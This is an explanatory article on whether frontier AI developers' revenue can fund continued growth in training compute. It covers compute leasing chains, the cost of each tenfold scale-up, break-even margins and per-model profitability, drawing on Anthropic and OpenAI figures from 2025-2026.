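# Whether AI revenue can pay for further growth in training compute

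## Who pays for AI computing, and when

AI models run on specialized chips, with many thousands working together in data centers. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. Buying or renting these chips is the biggest expense for companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Whether these companies can keep using more chips every year depends partly on how much their customers pay, and partly on who provides the money until that revenue arrives.

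A developer uses its chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model ("compute" means computing power in general). Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Customers pay for inference but not directly for training, so a developer has to recover the cost of training later from what it charges for inference, much as a drug company recovers the cost of trials from the price of its pills.

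A training run costs the same however many people use the model, while inference costs rise roughly in proportion to use, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. At present training and research take the larger share, at least at Anthropic. Figures from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Together, these figures suggest that roughly three quarters of the compute spending went on models and experiments that were not yet earning anything. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the total implied by Sacra's figures, so it probably includes other research costs.

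Developers compare training runs by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a run of 10^28 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^26. They have kept increasing the size of their runs because larger runs have produced better models regularly enough for a developer to estimate the gain before spending the money, and because no developer wants to stop while its rivals continue. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI credits the scaling of compute with much of AI's progress so far, though better algorithms have also mattered a great deal.

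*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to chips equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### One dollar, from the customer down

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About 43 cents went on everything else, including salaries, and about 8 cents remained as operating profit. In the third quarter, compute spending rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and the profit became a loss of 3 cents, according to the results in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

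Most of the compute money goes to cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out the chips inside them. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also rented from SpaceX. Cloud companies pay for electricity, keep a margin, and use the rest to recover what they spent on buildings and chips. They buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, or have them made to their own designs, as Google does with TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. Chip companies in turn pay their own suppliers. Memory alone made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

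In the order described above, the customer's money pays for everything, but the payments come due in nearly the reverse order. The chip company expects payment around delivery, the cloud company then waits years for the rent, and the developer waits for customers who may not have signed up yet. Outside investors provide the money needed during the wait at each step.

The gap between an AI developer's planned spending and its revenue can be several times that revenue. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) was below $9 billion. Developers cover such gaps by selling shares and borrowing. The large cloud companies can also use money from older businesses, such as advertising, retail and office software, but they raise outside money as well. Google, for example, planned to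 raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

The chain can be longer than three links. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's $50 billion plan, institutional investors lent $3.2 billion to subsidiaries that the site developer, TeraWulf, set up for the project. According to Epoch AI, these subsidiaries put up the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a newer cloud company, which supplies the space to Anthropic. A separate company, set up to borrow money for the hardware, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. A dollar that a customer spends on Claude may therefore pass through Anthropic, Fluidstack and a TeraWulf subsidiary before it repays an investor who lent the money before construction began.

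| Role | Main companies | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (part of SpaceX), and the AI labs inside Google and Meta | Customers and investors, or the parent company |
| Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Oracle, and by convention Meta | Rent from developers, older businesses, borrowing |
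| Neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips | CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Fluidstack | Rent from developers and hyperscalers, heavy borrowing |
| Site developers | TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 | Rent from cloud companies, project loans |
| Chip suppliers | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Sales to whoever owns the data center |
| Lenders | Apollo, Blackstone, banks, insurers | Savings and capital that they manage |

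Several companies appear in more than one row. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini points out. SpaceX develops its own models through xAI but also rents one of its largest data centers to Anthropic.

Frontier developers use only some of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute probably had less than half of the working total at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and advertisers pay for those chips. The sales of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore do not have to support the whole $1 trillion a year of AI spending.

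### Owning and renting

A company that owns a cluster of AI chips pays for it almost entirely in advance. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to run. A company that rents chips pays over the life of its contract. Google and Meta mostly own their AI chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion for capacity still to come, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Renting on this scale moves the up-front payment to the landlord, who borrows against the tenant's promise to pay and charges the tenant for the cost and the risk.

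The price of computing depends heavily on how long the buyer commits. Anthropic told investors that computing on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic, Amended*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reports that Anthropic bought about $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half its compute bill. In return for the higher price, the buyer can leave early, but so can the supplier. From early 2027, either Anthropic or its supplier SpaceX can end their arrangement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose that capacity before its replacements open.

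A long lease is cheaper than a short one and much closer to ownership. If a developer signs a five-year lease that it cannot cancel, on chips that will be worth little after five years, it takes on most of the risk that an owner would have, because it owes the rent even if demand is lower than expected. The advantage over buying is that it can spread the payments over the five years.

### Profit and cash

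A company that owns AI computing hardware can report healthy profits and run short of cash in the same year, because profit spreads the cost of the hardware over several years while free cash flow subtracts it all when the company pays. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Depreciation is the accounting rule that spreads that cost over the years of use. Profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus all of that year's capex.

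A hypothetical cloud company buys $100 million of chips at the start of its first year and expects them to last five years. It rents them out for $40 million a year and spends $10 million a year on electricity and staff. Depreciation is $20 million a year, so it makes a profit of $10 million. But its free cash flow in the first year is minus $70 million, because operations bring in $30 million and the chips cost $100 million. The company then doubles its purchases each year on the same terms. The example ignores tax and interest.

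| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Rent from customers | 40 | 120 | 280 |
| Running costs | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| **Profit** | **10** | **30** | **70** |
| **Free cash flow** | **−70** | **−110** | **−190** |

Profit rises sevenfold, but the company still needs $370 million in outside funding over three years. If it stopped buying after the third year, two more years of rent would bring in $420 million and cover the whole amount. The shortage comes from growth, and it lasts as long as purchases grow too fast for the rent to cover them.

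Reported profit also depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If the company assumed four years instead of five, first-year depreciation would rise to $25 million and profit would halve to $5 million, but that year's cash flow would not change.

The hyperscalers are large, real examples of this company. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Anthropic, which rents its computing, shows the opposite pattern. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter, but most of it was a non-cash charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

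### Capacity first, revenue later

A developer has to order computing capacity long before it knows what the capacity will earn. CoreWeave put the wait between chip delivery and first income at about three months in May 2025, and at a matter of weeks by the end of that year. The site, power connection and building take much longer, and The Information describes projects that need years to finance and build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the lead time for building and reserving a data center at one to two years. Anthropic has already committed further ahead than that, signing for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

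Amodei has described how overestimating revenue could bankrupt an AI developer. In his example, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, revenue starts at about $10 billion a year and grows tenfold annually, which would take it past $1 trillion in roughly the time it takes to get a data center. A developer that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion a year of computing. If revenue then came to $800 billion, eighty times its starting level, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." In an interview that The Decoder covered, he calls the range of possible sales at the end of the lead time a "cone of uncertainty".

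Ordering much less computing capacity is safer because excess capacity reduces a company's margin, but a company that orders too little loses customers to competitors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that Anthropic was short of servers in April 2026, with paying customers running into usage limits and outages.

The contracts on the two sides of a developer make the guess riskier, because they bind it far more tightly than they bind its customers. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026 customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Anthropic's own spending commitments stood at $895.4 billion in its filing of November 2, mostly for compute and infrastructure. (Earlier counts from October run from $542 billion to $750 billion, depending on what they include.)

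Comparing $10.8 billion with $895.4 billion somewhat exaggerates the danger, because some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years and others depend on conditions that may never be met. The near-term bills are a better measure. Cape Fear Advisors put payments under longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, and listed the SpaceX rental separately, at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Together these could exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, even before staff costs. Unless Anthropic gives up the SpaceX capacity, it needs to grow, as it told investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

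A developer whose forecast proves too high can adjust somewhat. It can use its research chips to serve customers, which raises revenue within weeks or months if customers are waiting for capacity. It can also rent spare chips to a rival, as SpaceX did. Neither option helps much if demand falls short across the whole industry, because rivals will have spare chips too. The developer would still owe rent on buildings and chips that have already been bought, and its landlord would still owe loan payments.

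## What the next tenfold increase in training compute costs

At the pace of recent years, a training run that uses ten times as much compute as the last costs about six and a half times as much on rented chips. Cost rises more slowly than compute because chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year. The cost multiplier, the factor by which spending rises, is different for a company that buys its chips. It is different again for a developer's compute budget, which is everything the developer spends on computing in a year.

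### The cost multiplier

The rental cost of a training run is the number of operations it uses divided by the number of operations a dollar of rent buys. If the next run uses ten times as many operations, and a dollar buys h times as many operations by then, the run costs 10/h times as much.

The value of h depends on how long the increase takes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, roughly the same rate as the compute used in the largest training runs, and that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. Hardware improves by a factor of about 1.55 in that time, so spending has to grow by a factor of 10/1.55, or about 6.5. That is 4/1.3, or about 3.1-fold, a year.

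A developer that scales up more slowly pays less for each tenfold increase, because chips improve in the meantime. If its compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would take two and a half years to reach a training run ten times larger, which would cost 5.2 times as much. A chip shortage can raise the cost, because rents can rise even while chips improve. Epoch AI estimated that hourly chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a dollar of rent bought the same number of operations at the end of the 1.7 years as at the start, a run ten times larger would cost ten times as much.

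A company that buys its chips can save money by running them for longer. A training run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips, so if runs lengthen by a factor of d, the capital cost of the cluster is multiplied by 10/(h × d). Since 2020 the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Over 1.7 years that makes d about 1.75, and the multiplier for the cluster falls to 3.7. A company that rents its chips saves nothing this way, because renting half as many chips for twice as long costs the same.

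The compute budget covers experiments and inference as well as the training run. If the training run's share of the budget rises by a factor of s, the total budget has to rise by a factor of only 10/(h × s). A developer that doubled this share could train a model with ten times as much compute on a budget 3.2 times as large.

| What the money pays for | Assumption, with compute growing 4x a year | Cost of a tenfold increase |
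|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for the run | Chips improve 1.3x a year | 6.5x |
| Renting chips for the run | Rent per operation stays flat | 10x |
| Buying the cluster | Runs lengthen 1.4x a year | 3.7x |
| Buying the cluster | Run length stays the same | 6.5x |
| The whole compute budget | The run's share doubles | 3.2x |
| The whole compute budget | The run's share halves | 12.9x |

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

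Developers can save little more by making training runs longer. A run largely keeps the chips and training methods it starts with, so a developer that starts later and aims for the same release date has less time but better chips and methods. Beyond a certain run length, starting later produces a better model.

Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of r a year, and that the finishing date and the spending on chips are fixed. A training run of T years then yields useful computation proportional to T × e^(−rT). The factor e^(−rT) accounts for the improvement that the developer gives up by starting T years before the finish. The yield is largest when the run lasts 1/r years.

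Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length for a training run is then about 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is this short mainly because of algorithmic progress. With hardware progress alone, the best length would be more than three years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be less than six months.

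The formula overstates how tied a developer is to the chips and methods it starts a run with. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips partway through a run, so it leaves budget growth out of its main estimate, which would otherwise be shorter. A developer can also keep training an existing model with newer methods, which makes it harder to say when one run ends and another begins.

If the trend since 2020 continues, training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI fitted that trend to 38 large models. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, either training compute grows more slowly or developers use more chips for each run, by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. An owner's multiplier then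 rises from 3.7 back to 6.5, so the same tenfold increase in compute needs about 75% more capital.

### From gigawatts to yearly rent

AI companies usually state their plans in gigawatts of electric power. Comparing the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center with a year's revenue requires converting the $38 billion upfront cost into a yearly one and adding the $0.9 billion in running costs.

Epoch AI counts a yearly cost of about 24 cents for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the longer-lived buildings. These amounts repay the purchase price and give investors a normal return. With running costs, the total comes to $8.5 billion a year for a large US cloud company that owns the site. Electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, at the average industrial price Epoch AI uses, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

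The useful life of the chips matters far more. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. A cloud company that expects seven years and gets three has therefore charged its tenants far too little.

A data center's capacity in gigawatts can mean either the power that reaches its servers or the power of the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's database of large data centers gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a data center announced as "one gigawatt" can cost almost 50% more if the figure refers to server power.

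Tenants generally pay more than the owner's cost, and the capacity figures in Epoch AI's survey of frontier developers allow a rough check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its average capacity was midway between those figures, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt that year. Its planned $50 billion for 2026 gives a similar result if capacity reaches the five or six gigawatts that some outside forecasters expect by the end of the year.

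Anthropic seems to have paid less, at least early in 2026. Its bill was around $3 billion in the first quarter, and OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Those figures work out to under $9 billion a year per gigawatt, perhaps because Anthropic relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google design themselves. A fair range for rent is therefore $9 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. It could be wrong by a few billion either way, because nobody outside these companies knows their average capacity well.

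These figures give a rough cost for OpenAI's next tenfold increase. In 2024 and 2025, its power capacity tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so ten times the computing power takes about six times the electricity. That means going from 1.9 gigawatts to about 12, which fits OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The extra ten gigawatts would cost around $380 billion to build, and cloud companies and their lenders would pay most of it. Renting the full 12 would cost roughly $110 billion to $160 billion a year.

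### The final run and everything else

Only a small part of that rent would pay for any one model's final training run, the run that produces the released version. Epoch AI counts this run separately from the experimental "derisking" runs that prepare for it. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models.

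The 10% is approximate because it rests on press reports of OpenAI's finances. The reports that Epoch AI used in another analysis list $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research, which would put the share nearer 12%. Either way, experiments cost several times more than final runs. Developers try most ideas on small models first, because many ideas fail and a failure at full size is expensive. A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip much of this experimentation and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

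For other companies, the available figures separate research from inference but do not show spending on final training runs. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published audited figures when they went public in January 2026, and research took an even larger share of their compute spending. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million, respectively, in the first half of that year.

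Total compute budgets have grown about as fast as the cost multiplier requires. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. That is close to the rate needed for fourfold annual growth in computing power, which should multiply costs by 3.1 a year. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

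Fourfold growth in spending, combined with a 30% hardware gain, would mean Anthropic's computing power grew more than fivefold a year. The true figure is probably lower, because about half of its third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term computing.

Anthropic's contracts point to further growth in its spending on computing. *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. That is nearly three times as much per month as Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026.

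### The models under 10^26

Most of Anthropic's training runs have not grown as fast as its budget. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. Kaplan added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

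A run of that size is cheap for these companies. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s would take three months to complete 10^26 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent roughly 70 times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

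This size was not new for Anthropic either. In March 2025, the company said that its Sonnet 3.7 model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). More than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 operations, even though its compute spending had grown several-fold.

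*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the disclosed figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. The disclosure therefore rules out a large hidden cost at that stage. But Kaplan was writing about "most" models, and a company that released several modest models and one enormous one could truthfully write the same.

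In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, says that some of the Opus models seem to have used fewer than 10^26 operations, while Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the generation after it. These estimates are uncertain. Nesov previously expected the next generation to use 6 × 10^27 operations, and after Kaplan's article also halved an estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

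Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If so, the operation count for Opus 4.8 understates the compute needed to produce it, unless Anthropic included part of Mythos 5's training in that count.

The cost also depends on the precision of the operations. An H100 calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Nesov notes that it is unclear which kind of operation Anthropic's figure counts, so 10^26 operations could cost $140 million in chip time or half that.

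The disclosure does show that a developer can sometimes advance the frontier with a run that takes up a tiny part of its budget. One reason is that better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Another is the cost of serving customers. A smaller model needs less computing for each answer, which matters a great deal to a company whose customers are running into usage limits.

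Research computing now also goes to AI coding agents. OpenAI's researchers increasingly give them work, and the value of that usage at list prices was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That spending increases the research budget without making any training run larger.

Individual training runs have shrunk before while research budgets grew. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used around 100 times as much as the one before. At the time, extra post-training improved models more per dollar than larger pre-training runs did. Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be temporary because OpenAI's compute supply was growing faster than its training runs, which left room for a much larger run.

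Policy can also affect the size of training runs. Nesov says the run for Anthropic's next, larger generation is delayed until January 2027, and links the delay to the company's voluntary steps to pace AI development. A shortage of money would not explain such a delay.

### Which cost needs funding

Anthropic could pay for the next tenfold increase in the compute of a single training run out of what it already spends. At unchanged prices, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first nine months of 2026, if research still takes three quarters of its compute spending, as it did in the first half of the year. OpenAI gave the same share to final runs in 2024. Completing the run in nine months would take about 107,000 H100s, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more at the end of 2025.

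This reserve covers roughly one tenfold increase. A run of 10^28 operations, 1.7 years later, would cost about $9 billion, and a developer would need a research budget of about $90 billion a year to keep that run to a tenth of its research compute. Beyond that point, runs can grow only as fast as budgets do, unless developers cut back on the experiments they use to learn how to train the next model.

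Outside funding is therefore needed for the whole compute budget and the data centers behind it. The rent is the same whether the chips are used for training, experiments or customers, so a small final training run does not reduce it. But if a shortage of money stopped budgets from growing, the largest runs could continue for some time by taking chips from experiments or customers.

When every use of computing grows tenfold, the multiplier of 6.5 applies to the whole budget. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so ten times as much computing would cost it around $260 billion a year. Its known plans would add computing more slowly than the recent trend. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Tripling its gigawatts in two years,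 with chips improving at the usual rate, would multiply its computing power by about five, for a yearly rent of $135 billion to $195 billion. A tenfold increase by the end of 2028 would require deals that Anthropic has not yet signed.

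## How much revenue a compute budget requires

A developer that funds research from its own sales needs more than a dollar of revenue for each dollar of research, because part of that revenue pays for serving customers. How much more it needs depends mainly on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers (mostly inference).

### The break-even condition

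Let R be a year's revenue, g the gross margin, T the spending on training and research compute, and O all other costs, such as salaries and marketing. Serving customers costs (1 − g)R, which leaves gR for everything else. The developer pays its own way when

gR = T + O

If gR is smaller than T + O, investors or lenders have to supply the difference.

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on training and research compute and $5 billion on other costs, and has a gross margin of 50%. To break even, it needs revenue of $25 billion / 0.5 = $50 billion. Half of that revenue pays for inference, so its total compute budget, including training and research, is $45 billion, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned for 2026.

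Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion, a gross margin of 40%, research compute costs of $4.1 billion and other costs of $2.9 billion. At that margin, it would have needed $17.5 billion of revenue to break even, almost four times what it earned. Its gross profit covered only $1.8 billion of those costs, so it had to find the other $5.2 billion elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for each dollar of revenue, according to the investor Tunguz. Its gross margin was therefore negative, and more sales on those terms would have increased its loss.

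Estimates of the revenue required can depend heavily on what they assume about the cost of free users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $15 billion on research and development and about $8.8 billion on inference, almost half of it for free users. If the cost of free users grows in proportion to revenue, OpenAI's margin is about 33%, and it needs about $45 billion of revenue to cover its research and development. If that cost stays fixed while the number of paying customers grows, the margin on each new sale is about 66%, and OpenAI needs $29 billion. Both revenue figures leave out the cost of marketing and administration.

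Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, considers gross margin the wrong measure for an AI developer because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train models in the afternoon. He prefers to look at the return on all of a company's compute, according to *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026), Invest Like the Best's notes on a podcast interview he gave in May. The break-even condition can also be written without separating inference from other compute. Since inference costs (1 − g)R, a developer breaks even when R = C + O, where C is its whole compute budget. But a forecast still needs the margin, which determines how much of any additional revenue is left for research.

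### What a tenfold increase requires

At the recent pace, compute grows tenfold in 1.7 years and its cost grows about 6.5-fold. If the developer with $50 billion of revenue increases everything in proportion to that cost, it will spend $130 billion on research compute and $32.5 billion on other costs, and it will need $325 billion of revenue. Its revenue and compute spending would both grow about 3.1x a year. A developer whose compute spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, needs fourfold revenue growth unless its ratios improve.

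A higher margin of 70% lowers the revenue required to about $232 billion, which means revenue must grow 2.5x a year. Slower growth in compute also makes the target easier to reach. If compute grows 2.5x a year, the tenfold increase in compute costs only 5.2 times as much.

| Growth in compute | Time to a tenfold increase | Gross margin at the end | Revenue needed | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
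| 4x a year | 1.7 years | 50% | $325 billion | 3.1x |
| 4x a year | 1.7 years | 70% | $232 billion | 2.5x |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5 years | 50% | $259 billion | 1.9x |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5 years | 70% | $185 billion | 1.7x |

The slower path helps mostly by giving the developer more time. At a 50% margin, the required final revenue is only a fifth lower, but the developer has ten more months to reach it.

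A margin of 70% is plausible. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Tunguz quotes, puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt, which would give a margin of 70% to 80% on the chips that serve customers. Raising the margin from 50% to 70% reduces the revenue needed by 29%, and even if inference cost nothing, the revenue needed would fall by only half. But once the margin stops rising, revenue has to grow as fast as costs again.

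An estimate of $5 billion for other costs is probably too low for a developer of this size. Anthropic spent about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue on everything except compute in the second quarter of 2026. A developer with $20 billion of other costs would need $80 billion of revenue at the start. But salaries and marketing can grow more slowly than compute. If they only doubled while research compute rose 6.5-fold, the developer would need $340 billion of revenue at a 50% margin, so its revenue would have to grow 2.4x a year. A company with high staff costs therefore needs more revenue at the start, but that revenue can grow more slowly afterward.

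If revenue falls behind these rates, the shortfall soon becomes very large. Suppose the developer with $50 billion of revenue keeps to the faster path, but its revenue only doubles each year. After 1.7 years it has $158 billion of revenue and $79 billion of gross profit, against costs of $162.5 billion, so outside investors have to supply about $83 billion that year.

Frontier developers' revenue has grown faster than the model requires. Early in 2026, Epoch AI found that since reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. Growth rates like these usually fall as a company gets larger, and Kahn reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus to expect this.

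### The research share and the price of a token

If compute is its only cost, a developer breaks even when the share of its compute budget spent on research equals its gross margin. With a 50% margin, it can spend up to half of its compute budget on research without losing money. Salaries and marketing lower that limit, to 44% if they take a tenth of revenue. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on research with a margin of 40%, which is why it needed so much outside money.

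Each extra dollar of research compute requires 1/g dollars of revenue, which is $2 at a 50% margin and about $1.43 at 70%. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI progress is fast, a developer should spend more than half of its compute on research and make no profit. Amodei answered that diminishing returns make a very high share unattractive. He said that raising the share from 50% to 70% would produce a model only about 1.4 times as large, and that at a budget of $100 billion the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying engineers.

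Falling prices affect both a developer's margin and how much it has to sell. Developers charge businesses mostly by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If the price of a token and the cost of producing it both halve, the margin stays the same, but the developer has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that AI can keep getting cheaper, but customers' total spending has to keep rising for developers to make a profit.

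If competition lowers the price while costs stay the same, the effect is much larger. A 20% price cut reduces a 50% margin to 37.5%. The developer with $25 billion of research and other costs then needs $67 billion of revenue instead of $50 billion, which means selling 67% more tokens. Anthropic's prospectus lists forced price cuts as a risk, according to Kahn.

Rao says that when Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models, usage grew enough to raise revenue. But the money available for research can fall even when revenue rises. If a 20% price cut raises usage by 30%, revenue rises by 4%, but a developer that started with a 50% margin loses 22% of its gross profit. Anthropic's gross profit would have grown if usage rose by much more than 30%, or if serving the models had become cheaper in the meantime.

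The supply of chips also limits how fast volume can make up for lower prices, because developers need chips to produce tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If a developer's revenue has to grow 3.1x a year and its supply of tokens grows at most fourfold, its average price can fall by no more than about 23% a year.

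The price of a fixed level of ability falls much faster than that. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI figure that puts the decline at a median factor of 50 per year. A developer can keep its average price up only if customers keep moving to newer models that are worth more to them, so its revenue depends on the same research that the revenue is meant to fund.

### Whether each model pays for itself

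Amodei argues that a developer can lose a lot of money even if every model it builds is a good investment. In one example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. That same year, the developer spends $10 billion training the next model, so its accounts show a $7 billion loss. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* recounts a smaller version that Amodei had earlier given to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in which a $100 million model earns $200 million while its successor costs $1 billion.

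Suppose a model brings in k times its development cost in gross profit before a newer one replaces it, and the newer one, developed in the meantime, costs m times as much. The model pays for itself if k is greater than 1, but the company makes money only if k is greater than m. In Amodei's example, k is 3 and m is 10. If compute spending grows 3.1x a year, a model sold for one year has to bring in more than 3.1 times its development cost for the company to make money. If spending stopped growing, m would fall to 1, and the company would make money on any model that earned back more than its own cost.

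Amodei expects spending to level off eventually, because compute is growing about threefold a year and he does not think AI can raise economic growth above 10% to 20% a year. The argument holds only if k stays above 1 after that. Patel objected that a developer with no new model would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margin, because customers pay well only for the best model available. That makes research look more like a running cost than a one-time investment.

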